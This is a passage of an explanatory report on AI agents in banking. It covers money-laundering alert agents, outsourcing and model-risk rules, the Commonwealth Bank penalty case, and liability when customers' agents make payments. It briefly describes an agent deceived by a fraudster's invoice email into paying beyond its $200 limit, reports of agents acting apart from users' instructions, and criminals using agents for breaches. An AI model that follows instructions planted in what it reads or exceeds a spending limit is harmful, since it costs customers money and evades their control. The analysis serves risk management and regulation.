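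A further rule affects any agent that can release money. If the bank suspects that a payment involves the proceeds of crime, it must hold the payment until it has sent a report and followed any instructions from the financial intelligence unit. If it hears nothing within three working days, it may assess the risk and proceed. The bank need not hold the payment if doing so is impossible or would hamper the pursuit of the people behind it. The bank should therefore block the agent's release tool for a customer as soon as the agent or anyone at the bank records a suspicion about that customer. Otherwise, one copy of the agent could draft a report on the building firm while another released the firm's next payment.

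### When a vendor runs the agent

The regulation also bars a bank from outsourcing certain tasks, with narrow exceptions for reporting within a group and for some investment funds. These tasks include deciding a customer's risk profile, deciding to take on a customer, reporting suspicious activity, and approving the criteria for detecting it. For tasks it can outsource, the bank must notify its supervisor before the work starts, and the bank remains fully liable. It must also be able to show that it understands the reasoning behind the vendor's work.

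If a vendor runs the alert agent as a service, these limits apply in addition to the conditions on automated decisions.

| Task | The bank runs the agent | A vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence and draft a report | Allowed | Allowed once the bank has notified its supervisor |
| Set a customer's risk profile | A person must intervene if the result changes the level of checks | The bank must decide |
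| Open an account | A person must intervene | The bank must decide |
| Close an account | A person must intervene | Not on the outsourcing list, but a person must still intervene |
| Close an alert without a report | No person required | Unclear |
| Send a report | The compliance officer must send it | Not allowed |
| Change the criteria for suspicion | The agent may propose changes for the bank to approve | The vendor may propose changes, but the bank must approve them |

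Closing alerts is the hardest case. The list covers "reporting", and a vendor's agent that closes 19,600 of the day's 20,000 alerts files no reports but in effect decides that the bank will not report those customers. A cautious bank would treat the decision not to report as part of reporting. It would let the vendor's agent recommend closures but would make the decisions itself, perhaps through a second agent that it controls. This would satisfy the outsourcing rule but might not improve the decisions.

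A bank may not outsource the approval of criteria, but a vendor can change the criteria in practice by switching models. Suppose the bank approves the instruction "escalate cash deposits that are unusual for the business", and the vendor then switches to a model that classifies fewer deposits as unusual. The wording is the same, but the bank has not approved the change in how it is applied. The bank can deal with this by approving results as well as wording, for example a set of 500 test cases and the decision it expects on each. If a new model decides some of them differently, the bank has to approve the change before the model goes live.

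The regulation seems written for an outside firm whose staff follow a written manual. Any subcontractor must apply the bank's own policies, which makes sense for a call center. It is less clear what the rule requires of a model developer that serves thousands of companies and receives the bank's policies only as text in a prompt. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) must issue guidelines on outsourcing by July 10, 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, so banks may have to sign contracts before they see the guidelines.

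### Testing the agent after SR 21-8

Until April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), or SR 21-8, gave American banks specific guidance on testing their anti-money-laundering systems. The agencies wrote it to answer banks' questions about how the model risk guidance of the time applied to these systems. It had no legal force and left each bank to decide whether a system was a model. A simple tool that flagged every transaction above a set value probably did not count as one.

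In the statement, the agencies recognized that these systems differ from most other models. Catching suspicious activity matters more than efficiency, so a bank might reasonably accept more false alerts. A bank may need to change its system quickly as criminals adapt, and it could make less important changes without revalidating the whole model. Banks often lack information about outcomes, so they cannot run some ordinary tests. The agencies also did not expect a bank to test the same system twice, once as a model and once for its anti-money-laundering program. A bank using a vendor's model remained responsible for compliance and needed a plan in case the model became unavailable or unreliable.

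Much of this would have suited the alert agent. But when SR 26-2 replaced the earlier guidance, the agencies issued no separate guidance on money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). SR 26-2 now covers statistical monitoring models but not agents. In it, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies generally consider models that help meet regulatory requirements riskier than others.

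The practical loss is modest because SR 26-2 is itself flexible and the legal duties have not changed. A bank must still have a reasonably designed anti-money-laundering program with internal controls and independent testing. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a commentary on the 2021 statement, pointed out that a regulator could easily find a bank in breach of this duty if it uses automated monitoring without proper testing. The same reasoning applies to an agent that closes alerts.

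### What regulators think of AI in this work

FinCEN wants banks to use more AI. In *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), a fact sheet on its April proposal, the agency says its director would consider a bank's use of innovative tools such as AI when deciding whether to take enforcement action. The tools would have to demonstrate that the bank's program is effective, so buying an agent would not be enough to count in the bank's favor. FinCEN also shares banks' concerns about applying model risk principles to anti-money-laundering work. The fact sheet does not mention agents specifically.

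The proposal distinguishes between designing a program and running it. If a bank has designed its program properly, FinCEN would generally act only against a "significant or systemic" failure to run it. The law firm Pillsbury quotes FinCEN's assurance that banks that experiment responsibly with new technology will not face extra enforcement risk. A bank that adopts new technology to reduce risk may still have to update its risk assessment, according to FinCEN (2026).

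FinCEN's rule was still only a proposal in late October, according to Morrison Foerster. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* notes that the rule would take effect twelve months after FinCEN finalizes it, so it is unlikely to bind banks before late 2027. The OCC and FDIC proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee urged FinCEN in June to go further and let banks adopt AI throughout their programs.

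Since March 31, 2026, Australian law has required banks to build their anti-money-laundering programs around their own assessment of risk, instead of following the two-part program it previously prescribed. This makes it easier to fit an agent into the program, but the bank has to justify using one.

The EU regulation refers to "AI systems" and "automated processes" rather than agents, but either term would cover the alert agent. Under the regulation, banks in a formal partnership for exchanging information about suspicious customers may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. This is a sensible precaution, because one agent's mistake about the building firm could otherwise spread to every bank in the partnership.

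Internationally, the FATF seems to have priorities other than AI. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's report on an October summit, lists the FATF's priorities for 2026 to 2028 as fraud, a more effective risk-based approach, and information sharing between public bodies and companies. The summit's participants made non-binding recommendations on AI, including human accountability for material decisions, defined levels of autonomy, and explanations good enough to use in court.

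### Commonwealth Bank and the repeated mistake

The best guide to how a court might treat an agent that makes the same mistake thousands of times is the case against Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which the Federal Court of Australia decided in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018). In 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them to accounts instantly. It later added a new code for cash deposits but did not update the software that looked for large deposits to report. As a result, the bank filed 53,506 reports late, covering about 95% of the large cash transactions that went through the machines between November 2012 and September 2015.

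Nobody at the bank noticed the problem until AUSTRAC pointed out anomalies in its reports. By then, police were investigating laundering syndicates connected with 1,656 of the transactions, worth about A$17.5 million. The bank argued in its defence that a single systems error had caused all the late reports, according to InvestorDaily's *CBA admits AML/CTF contraventions*.

The late reports accounted for only A$125 million of the A$700 million penalty. The bank and AUSTRAC agreed on how to divide the total, and the judge accepted their approach.

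| Failure | Breaches | Penalty | Average per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk assessment and controls for the machines | 14 | A$180 million | A$12.9 million |
| Too little monitoring of certain customers | 80 | A$170 million | A$2.1 million |
| Late reports of large cash transactions | 53,506 | A$125 million | A$2,336 |
| Late or missing reports of suspicion | 149 | A$125 million | A$839,000 |
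| Faulty automated monitoring of 778,370 accounts | Unknown | A$100 million | Unknown |

Given these averages, a penalty can't be predicted by multiplying the number of breaches by a fixed amount. If every late cash report had drawn the average penalty for a late or missing report of suspicion, the total would have been about A$45 billion. The 53,506 breaches had a single cause, which made the penalty for each one much smaller, but the total was still large.

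The error behind forty of the missing or late suspicion reports is the closest to one an agent might make. In each case, the bank had already reported the customer for similar activity within the previous three months and wrongly believed that it did not have to report again. The court accepted that these breaches were a single course of conduct because they came from one misunderstanding, but the penalty for them was still A$55 million.

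Somebody could write that misunderstanding into the alert agent's instructions. If 400 of the day's 20,000 alerts deserve a report, and a tenth of those repeat a pattern the bank reported recently, the agent would miss 40 reports a day. In one day it would match the number of breaches that Commonwealth Bank's staff accumulated over several years, and after 90 days it would have missed 3,600 reports.

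A court might again treat the mistake as a single course of conduct if the bank found the error itself and reported it quickly, but that seems much less likely if employees had warned managers about the instruction. The proposed American test could be stricter for banks that use agents. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that minor deficiencies would not automatically count as a failure, but data problems that materially impair a bank's ability to reduce its risks could. Because an agent repeats its mistake in every similar case, its failures are more likely to be systemic than a clerk's.

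The largest penalty in the table was for failing to assess and control the risk of the machines, and Australian rules at the time required banks to assess new technology before adopting it. This may be the most useful part of the case for a bank considering an agent. A bank assessing the alert agent would consider how a launderer might exploit it, for example by learning which explanations make it close an alert.

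Commonwealth Bank could have found its error by comparing the number of cash deposits of A$10,000 or more with the number of reports it sent. A bank has no such total for suspicious activity, but it can still investigate if an agent suddenly files fewer reports about one type of customer. It can also plant invented cases that should always lead to a report, including a repeat within three months.

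One advantage of agents is that a bank can recheck their work quickly after a failure. In 90 days, the alert agent would have handled 1.8 million alerts. Employees spending ten minutes on each would need 300,000 hours to find the missing reports. If the bank had saved the evidence, it could correct the agent's instruction and run many copies of the agent over the old alerts in days. Commonwealth Bank could not determine how many transactions its faulty monitoring had missed.

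### Missed crimes, needless reports and closed accounts

A bank can reduce missed reports by lowering its agent's threshold for reporting, but it will then report more innocent customers. This example compares two thresholds on the same 20,000 alerts, of which 400 deserve a report.

| Setting | Deserved reports sent | Needless reports | Deserved reports missed | Share of reports deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
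| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly reports 1% of the rest | 320 | 196 | 80 | 62% |
| Suspicious: catches 90%, wrongly reports 5% of the rest | 360 | 980 | 40 | 27% |

The suspicious setting finds 40 more cases a day but also produces 784 more needless reports, or about 20 for each extra case. If a needless report costs $200 in the time of bank staff and police, each extra case costs $3,920 to find. That would be good value for exposing a drug syndicate, but not for exposing a plumber who had underpaid a little tax.

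The cost is higher if reports lead banks to close accounts. Suppose 2% of needless reports lead to a closure, and each closure costs an innocent customer $20,000 in late wages, missed orders and time spent finding another bank. This adds an average of $400 to the cost of each needless report, which raises the cost of finding each extra case to $11,760. Roughly 7,200 innocent customers a year would lose their accounts under the suspicious setting, compared with about 1,400 under the strict one.

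The bank bears little of this burden. It can face a huge penalty for a missed report, but the EU regulation protects it from liability for reports made in good faith, even if no crime took place. In the past, the cost of staff time limited how many needless reports a bank would file. An agent that drafts reports for almost nothing removes most of that limit, but the police still have to read the reports. The preference for coverage in SR 21-8 made sense for alerts because an investigator would check them before the bank reported anyone. It makes less sense if an agent turns alerts directly into reports.

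Banks also face pressure to close accounts. Commonwealth Bank's monitoring failed partly because the bank gave too little thought to ending relationships with risky customers. Another cause was that it gave customers 30 days' notice before closing their accounts and let them keep moving money in the meantime without tighter restrictions. An agent could help by restricting an account immediately, such as by blocking transfers abroad, while a person decides whether to close it. That person should look at the evidence rather than the number of reports, because ten reports by the same agent on the same pattern may all contain the same mistake.

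It is hard to know which setting is better because nobody has good figures for the benefits. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime reports that compliance spending is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while authorities still confiscate only small amounts and nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. The consultancy K2 Integrity says FinCEN's proposal leaves out some reforms, including more openness from FinCEN and the police about how they use banks' reports. A bank can count the reports its agent files, but without that information it has little idea how many were worth filing. If it had the information, it could tune the agent to produce reports that help investigators.

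## Agents that act for customers

A bank can test, limit and switch off its own AI agents. It has much less control over an agent that a customer has instructed to use the customer's account. In October 2026 several of the largest American banks restricted customers' agents, some of which were logging in with passwords that customers had given them. The rules on identifying customers and refunding payments assume that people operate bank accounts, so it is often unclear who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong company.

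### What banks found in October 2026

In September, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. It can send emails, book travel, and read a user's bank balances and transactions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). On October 13, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. Its chief financial officer added that the bank blocks some services that use customers' passwords to let agents move money (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*). JPMorgan is working on a safer way to give agents access.

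Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Its customers can still give some outside companies read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for their payments, and wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. The broker Charles Schwab is blocking agents that log in as customers, according to the Chinese news report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (财联社, 2026). Schwab plans a controlled connection that would give outside AI models access to balances and investment research but would not let them transfer money.

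Mills (2026) reported in Axios on October 22 that major American banks had detected outside agents inside customers' accounts and that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking them. The report relies on unnamed bank executives and other people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Mills names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks trying to contain the risk, but does not say that each had found an agent in an account.

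Most of the reported cases are less alarming than they sound, because the customers had generally given the agents their passwords willingly. The access was "unauthorised" only in the sense that the bank had not agreed to it. Mills's sources also described agents that telephoned call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence for independent action is weaker, because the same sources said that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. A bank sees the login and the payment but not the customer's instructions, so a strange payment could be the agent's mistake or exactly what the customer asked for.

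A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This is consistent with the report that Morgan Stanley blocks agents, because an agent that does what its user asks is not rogue, and a bank may block agents before they cause trouble. No public figures appear to exist for the number of agents the banks found or for any money customers lost.

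### Customer, representative or tool

In anti-money-laundering law, a customer is the person or organisation for whom the bank opens an account or provides a service. Before an American bank opens an account for an individual, it must obtain at least the person's name, date of birth, address and identification number. An AI agent has none of these and cannot own the money, sign the account agreement or go to prison, so it cannot be the customer.

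Some people act on a bank customer's behalf, such as a bookkeeper who pays a firm's bills or a daughter who manages her father's account under a power of attorney. Under the FATF's standards, banks should identify such people and verify that they have the customer's authority. British, EU and Australian laws include this duty, while the American rules focus on the customer and the owners of companies. A customer's AI agent also acts on the customer's behalf in the everyday sense, but it is not a person whom a bank can identify.

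The company that runs the agent is a legal person, so a bank could identify that company instead. For Muse, this would be Meta. But the bank would still not know what a particular customer had asked Muse to do, or whether she still wanted it done. If a customer runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, there may be no company to identify.

Existing law fits best when the agent is described as a tool through which the customer acts, like a web browser or a standing order. The bank then performs due diligence on the customer alone. But unlike a standing order, which makes the same payment every month, an agent may choose the payee, the amount and the time. A bank that ignores the agent in its due diligence may therefore misunderstand most of the activity on the account.

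Authentication checks that whoever is using an account is the customer the bank has already identified. It relies on something the customer knows, such as a password, something she has, such as a phone, or a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Authorisation means that she agreed to a particular payment. When people logged in for themselves, passing authentication was fairly good evidence that they had authorised the payment. If an agent has the customer's password and can read the security codes in her email, passing authentication shows only that the agent had what it needed to log in.

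### One payment that exceeds its instructions

Suppose the owner of the building firm gives an agent the password to her personal account and tells it to pay her electricity bill, up to $200. A fraudster has sent her an email in the electricity company's name, demanding $1,900. The agent finds the email, logs in, enters a security code from her inbox and pays the fraudster. The bank sees the right password and code, but it doesn't know about the $200 limit, which exists only in her conversation with the agent.

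In the United States, the answer depends mainly on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts. Under this rule, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The agent had no authority to pay $1,900, and the owner gained nothing from the payment. If the agent had paid a real $1,900 electricity debt, the owner would have benefited by owing less, and the transfer would not count as unauthorised.

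It is harder to say who initiated the transfer. Under Regulation E, a "person" is a human being or an organisation, so the software does not qualify. A bank could argue that the agent was the owner's tool and that she initiated the transfer. She could reply that the fraudster initiated it by tricking her agent, without any authority from her. The company that runs the agent could also be the initiator. No court appears to have settled this.

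Even if someone else initiated the payment, the owner may be liable under an exception for shared credentials. A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", a term that includes codes as well as cards. The regulation's official commentary applies this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If a court treats the agent, or the company behind it, the same way, the owner loses the whole $1,900.

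Without the exception, the transfer would count as unauthorised, and she would lose at most $50 if she reported the problem within two business days of learning of it. The limit would be $500 if she took longer, although she could lose more if she ignored a bank statement for over 60 days. Carelessness does not raise these limits, so a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection. American law is much stricter with a customer who shares a password on purpose than with one who exposes it by accident.

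That strictness makes sense for a family member, because a customer can judge her brother's honesty better than her bank can. It makes less sense for an agent, because she has little idea how often it mistakes false invoices for real ones, while its developer can test it on thousands of examples. Regulation E can apply to a company that provides a payment service without holding the account, if the company issues its own access device and has no agreement with the bank. A developer that gives customers a separate login for making bank payments might be covered. It is less clear whether the rule covers a developer whose agent uses the customer's existing bank password.

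If the agent had used the building firm's business account, Regulation E would not have applied. Under state law, liability for business payments depends largely on whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure it had agreed on with the customer. A firm that gave an agent its login would probably bear the loss.

### The same payment in Britain and the EU

British and EU payment rules put more weight on the customer's consent. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, and a record that someone used the right password does not necessarily prove that consent. The owner has a good argument that she consented only to one payment of up to $200. If she is right, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and she loses at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU.

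However, she loses this protection if she broke her duty to keep her credentials safe, deliberately or through gross negligence. A bank would argue that the breach was deliberate because she chose to give the agent her password. She might answer that she picked a well-known product and limited what it could spend. British and European law may thus lead to the same result as Regulation E, but their test is how serious her fault was, while Regulation E's is whom she gave access to.

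For most online payments, these rules also require the bank to use two independent checks, rather than a password alone, and to link them to the specific amount and payee. If the owner's phone had shown "$1,900" and an unfamiliar account number, she might have stopped the payment, but if she had approved it anyway, she would have authorised it. The check doesn't protect her if the agent also controls her phone.

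In Europe, an agent can avoid passwords by working through a licensed payment initiation service, a company with a legal right to start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If the company makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. The company must carry insurance or a similar guarantee for these claims. American law has no general equivalent, so the developer and the bank have to agree on who pays.

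The UK also makes banks reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into authorising a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The owner might still not get her money back. Her bank could argue that she authorised the payment by delegating it to the agent, but that the reimbursement scheme does not cover her because she never saw the email and the fraudster deceived only the agent.

| What happened | United States | UK and EU |
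|---|---|---|
| She shared her password and the agent exceeded its limit | She probably bears the full loss | She bears up to £35 or €50, or everything if sharing the password was a serious enough breach |
| She had told the bank to stop the agent before it paid | The bank | The bank |
| She approved the payment on her own phone | She does | She does, though the British scheme for scam victims may refund her |
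| A thief stole her password and used an agent of his own | The bank, apart from $50 if she reports it quickly | The bank, apart from £35 or €50, unless she was grossly negligent |

### Contracts that put the loss on the customer

American banks have been rewriting their terms to cover AI agents that act for customers. Under a Wells Fargo agreement that took effect on November 24, an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Citi has also told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do (PYMNTS, 2026, *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents*). Bank of America was more careful, warning customers by email that they could be responsible for an agent's activity, subject to applicable consumer protections (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand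 their passwords*).

Bank of America's qualification matters because American law does not let consumers waive their rights under Regulation E. If an account owner shares her password with an agent, Wells Fargo's clause probably adds little, since an exception in the regulation already makes her bear the loss. But if she tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, any transfer it makes afterwards is unauthorised under the regulation, and the bank's contract cannot change that. The clause could still save the bank money by discouraging customers from making claims.

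California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers also expect litigation, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that they think agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection law. Developers may also be held liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should not get immunity and that holding them accountable for their products was the best way to ensure safety. 财联社 notes that no federal law comprehensively divides responsibility between developers, the businesses that deploy agents and their users.

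### When unusual behavior becomes normal

Fraud monitoring depends on knowing how a customer usually behaves. A bank might know that the building firm's owner logs in from one phone, mostly between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., and makes about 20 payments a month. A login at 3 a.m. from a computer in a data centre would once have been a good reason to suspect a thief, but an agent acting for the owner may well log in that way every night.

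Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 50 of them by thieves. Data centres are the source of 45 of the thieves' logins and about 1,000 of the honest ones, so roughly 1 in 23 data-centre logins is a thief's. If agents running in data centres then start making 5% of the honest logins, data-centre logins rise to about 51,000, and only about 1 in 1,100 is a thief's. A data-centre login is now a much weaker warning sign, even though the thieves have not changed their methods.

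Some warning signs remain useful when an agent acts for a customer. A payment of $1,900 to a stranger is unusual for someone whose electricity bill is normally $150, whether a person or an agent makes it. Monitoring based on amounts and payees will therefore remain more reliable than monitoring based on typing speed, location or time of day. If the agent has its own login, the bank can also learn the agent's usual activity separately from the customer's. Software may behave more regularly than a person, which makes unusual activity easier to notice. But when a developer updates a popular agent, the behavior of thousands of customers' agents may change on the same day and trigger many false alarms.

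An agent can also make ordinary saving look like money laundering. A customer might tell her agent only to earn as much interest as it can, and the agent might then move $8,000 into a savings account at another bank every evening and back every morning. That makes about 60 transfers a month, and money passing quickly in and out of an account is a familiar sign of laundering. An investigator would normally ask the customer to explain the transfers, but she might not know the reason for them. The bank could avoid much of this confusion by asking customers whether they use an agent and what for, then checking whether the account's activity fits the answer. It should not accept "my agent did it" as a full explanation, because a launderer could say the same.

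Criminals also use agents. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime reports that criminals can rent agents along with other tools for fraud, and Hong describes a security group's account of a campaign in which three agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations. A bank that relaxed its monitoring for anything that looked like an agent would also be monitoring criminals' agents less closely.

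### What the proposed remedies prove

Banks, payment companies and developers have proposed several ways to let agents in more safely. Each one gives the bank evidence about something different.

| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent cannot move money through this connection | That it will keep the data private or give good advice |
| Approval of each payment | Someone using the customer's device accepted the amount and payee | That the customer read the details, or that the payee is honest |
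| Permission with limits | The customer agreed to payments of a certain kind and size | That she wanted this payment |
| Agent registration | Which company's agent is connecting | That the agent is following its instructions |
| Signed payment instructions | Nobody has altered the instruction since the customer signed it | That the instruction expresses what she meant |

Most banks already offer read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and they have long given it to budgeting apps. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from paying the $1,900, but the agent could still have shown the owner the false bill and advised her to pay it.

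In August, the German bank Scalable Capital began letting customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. But a customer who approves dozens of requests a week may stop reading them, much as a bank's own reviewers do.

Permission with limits already exists in the UK, where the largest banks must support it for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the bank enforces both. The limit for each period matters because, with only a $200 limit per payment, a confused agent could send the fraudster ten payments of $190 and lose the same $1,900. A monthly limit of $200 would stop it after the first payment. If the owner allowed payments only to the electricity company's account, the bank would block the first payment too.

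Registration, often called "know your agent" after banks' duty to know their customers, would give each agent a verifiable identity. The Global Coalition's October summit recommended know-your-agent controls. Meta is working with the software company Sierra on a standard nicknamed Poppy, which covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. In a typical scheme, the developer registers a cryptographic key, the agent signs each request with it, and the bank checks the signature against the register. A valid signature doesn't show whether the agent has made a mistake, such as misreading an invoice. An unregistered agent can avoid the check by posing as a person using a browser, so registration works only if developers have a reason to register legitimate agents and banks can detect unregistered ones. If banks run the register, they can exclude competitors, and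 a customer who runs her own open-weight agent may have no way to join.

Payment protocols add a record of what the customer agreed to. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programs that replace a customer's card number with a token for a particular agent. In a protocol that Google published the same year, the customer signs a digital mandate that limits what the agent may buy. For the electricity bill, the owner's phone would sign an instruction such as "pay this company up to $200 by Friday". Changing any digit would make the signature invalid, and the bank could automatically reject a $1,900 payment that arrived with this mandate.

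A mandate may help the owner most after something goes wrong, because it puts her $200 limit in a record that the bank holds instead of leaving it in a private conversation. If the bank then paid $1,900, it could hardly claim that she had authorised the payment. But the mandate would not help her against a false bill for $180 if she had signed only a spending limit and let the agent choose the payee.

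### The case for blocking agents, and against it

The banks have a strong security argument against customers giving agents their passwords. A password lets an agent do everything the customer can, including adding payees or changing a phone number, when she may only want help with a budget. The bank cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot set a lower limit for the agent, and it can lock out the agent only by locking out the customer too. If a developer stores thousands of customers' passwords, one breach exposes all of them.

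Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Publicly, regulators have said little, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment on reports that bank executives had contacted it about customers' agents. Under the resilience pillar of the OCC's November framework for examiners, as summarised by Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend problems with more consequential uses of AI, including external agents that come in through the bank's channels. The framework does not settle who should bear a loss. A bank could usefully test whether it can cut off one developer's faulty agent at 3 a.m. while the affected customers keep access to their accounts.

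Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The average American checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while some alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer who keeps $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year and could earn $330 or more elsewhere. Many people never move the money, but an agent would. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that found JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

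Wells Fargo's chief executive called such fears completely overblown because customers have long been able to move their savings online in minutes. But he underestimates how much a small effort puts people off. Still, the economist's figure assumes the extreme case in which banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, even though customers keep some of that money in their accounts to pay next week's bills.

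Banks are also building their own assistants while tightening their terms for outside ones, as Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna*. A bank that controls access to the account and sells a rival assistant has a conflict of interest. EU and British law deal with this by giving licensed companies a right of access. A bank can refuse a licensed company access only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must tell the regulator when it does.

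Security and competition lead to different policies, so the banks' next steps should show which matters more to them. A bank concerned mainly about security should be willing to admit an outside agent that has its own login, a low spending limit and a signed mandate. If it refused while letting its own assistant make the same payments, its security argument would be hard to believe. The evidence so far is mixed. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) found that the big banks all let outside agents see accounts but not move money. That fits the security argument, but it also keeps deposits at the banks, which fits a competitive motive.

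### The American data-access rule

In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the rule for applying it is unsettled. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have made banks share this data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. Banks sued, the CFPB decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime.

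By August 2026, the Trump administration was reviewing a new CFPB open-banking proposal (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). The bureau was moving to lift the ban on banks charging outside companies for data (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Experts predicted that either banks or fintech companies would sue, depending on the fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*). No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so banks have no enforceable duty under the 2024 rule to give agents free data.

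A new rule may not resolve the October dispute. The 2024 rule covered information sharing, which most of the banks already permit in some form, and did not give outside companies a general right to send payments from a customer's account.

The Dodd-Frank Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress meant agents in the legal sense, but a company that runs an AI agent could claim to be the user's representative. In 2025 the CFPB asked for views on who should count as a representative, including whether a representative must owe the consumer a duty of loyalty. If the new rule imposed that duty, many AI developers would have to change their terms or lose the right to consumers' data.

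Fees could also restrict agents more than other software, because agents may request data far more often. Suppose a bank charged a tenth of a cent per request. A budgeting app that checked an account twice a day would incur 73 cents in fees a year, while an agent that checked every ten minutes would incur about $53. A developer could probably cover the first amount in a free product but not the second.

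## Technology-neutral rules or rules written for agents

A technology-neutral rule states the outcome a bank must achieve and applies no matter what technology the bank uses. For example, a ban on paying people under sanctions binds a bank whether a clerk, a script or an AI agent releases the payment. A rule written for agents might require a person to approve every payment an agent releases. Most banking supervisors say they prefer neutral rules, but several now also publish advice on agents. Critics complain that banks have to guess how examiners will apply the existing rules.

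### The argument for neutrality

The usual argument for technology-neutral rules is that regulators care about outcomes, outcomes do not depend on the tool, and rules about a particular tool soon go out of date. If all three are true, a special rule for agents adds little besides paperwork, and a bank might keep a worse system to avoid that paperwork.

The premise about outcomes does not fit many banking duties, which require processes such as testing, planning and reporting. Supervisors require these processes because they cannot wait for a bank to collapse before deciding that its controls were poor. The processes often assume a human being. The duty to report suspicion requires somebody who can suspect, and Regulation E depends on which "person" initiated a transfer. Although neither rule mentions a technology, both are harder to apply to an agent than to a clerk.

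The pattern of mistakes depends on whether clerks or an agent do the work, even though a customer who loses $6,000 is equally poor either way. Suppose 417 clerks review the day's 20,000 alerts, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading a new fraud policy and getting all 48 of their alerts wrong. An agent that reviews every alert has the same 1% chance of misreading the policy. Both would make about 200 wrong decisions a day on average, but the agent would get either none or all 20,000 wrong on any given day. The chance of more than 1,000 wrong decisions is 1% with the agent and less than one in 300 million with the clerks. A rule could account for this difference and still be technology-neutral if it limited the number of errors on the worst day instead of the average number.

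The EU's AI Act is good evidence that specific rules become outdated. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no provisions for general-purpose models, the kind that now run most agents, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared the following year. Yet the American market access rule of 2010 and the EU's kill-function requirement for trading algorithms have not become outdated. Both address what software can do to a market, regardless of how the software works.

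Regulators could use the same approach for banks by basing rules on a system's permissions. One such rule might require any system that can release payments without a person's approval to have its own login, an hourly limit on total releases, and a shutdown procedure that the bank tests every year. The rule would cover the fixed script, the alert agent and whatever replaces them, and an examiner could check each requirement. Some advice specific to agents would still be useful, because only a system that reads language can follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

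### What regulators have chosen

| Authority | What mainly applies to a bank's agents | What it has written with agents or generative AI in mind |
|---|---|---|
| APRA | Binding standards such as CPS 230 | Parts of its April 2026 letter |
| Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC | General powers over unsafe or unsound practices | The OCC's framework for its own examiners |
| PRA | SS1/23 and rules on resilience and outsourcing | Discussions with firms |
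| FCA | The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime | Expectations for agents, published in November 2026 |
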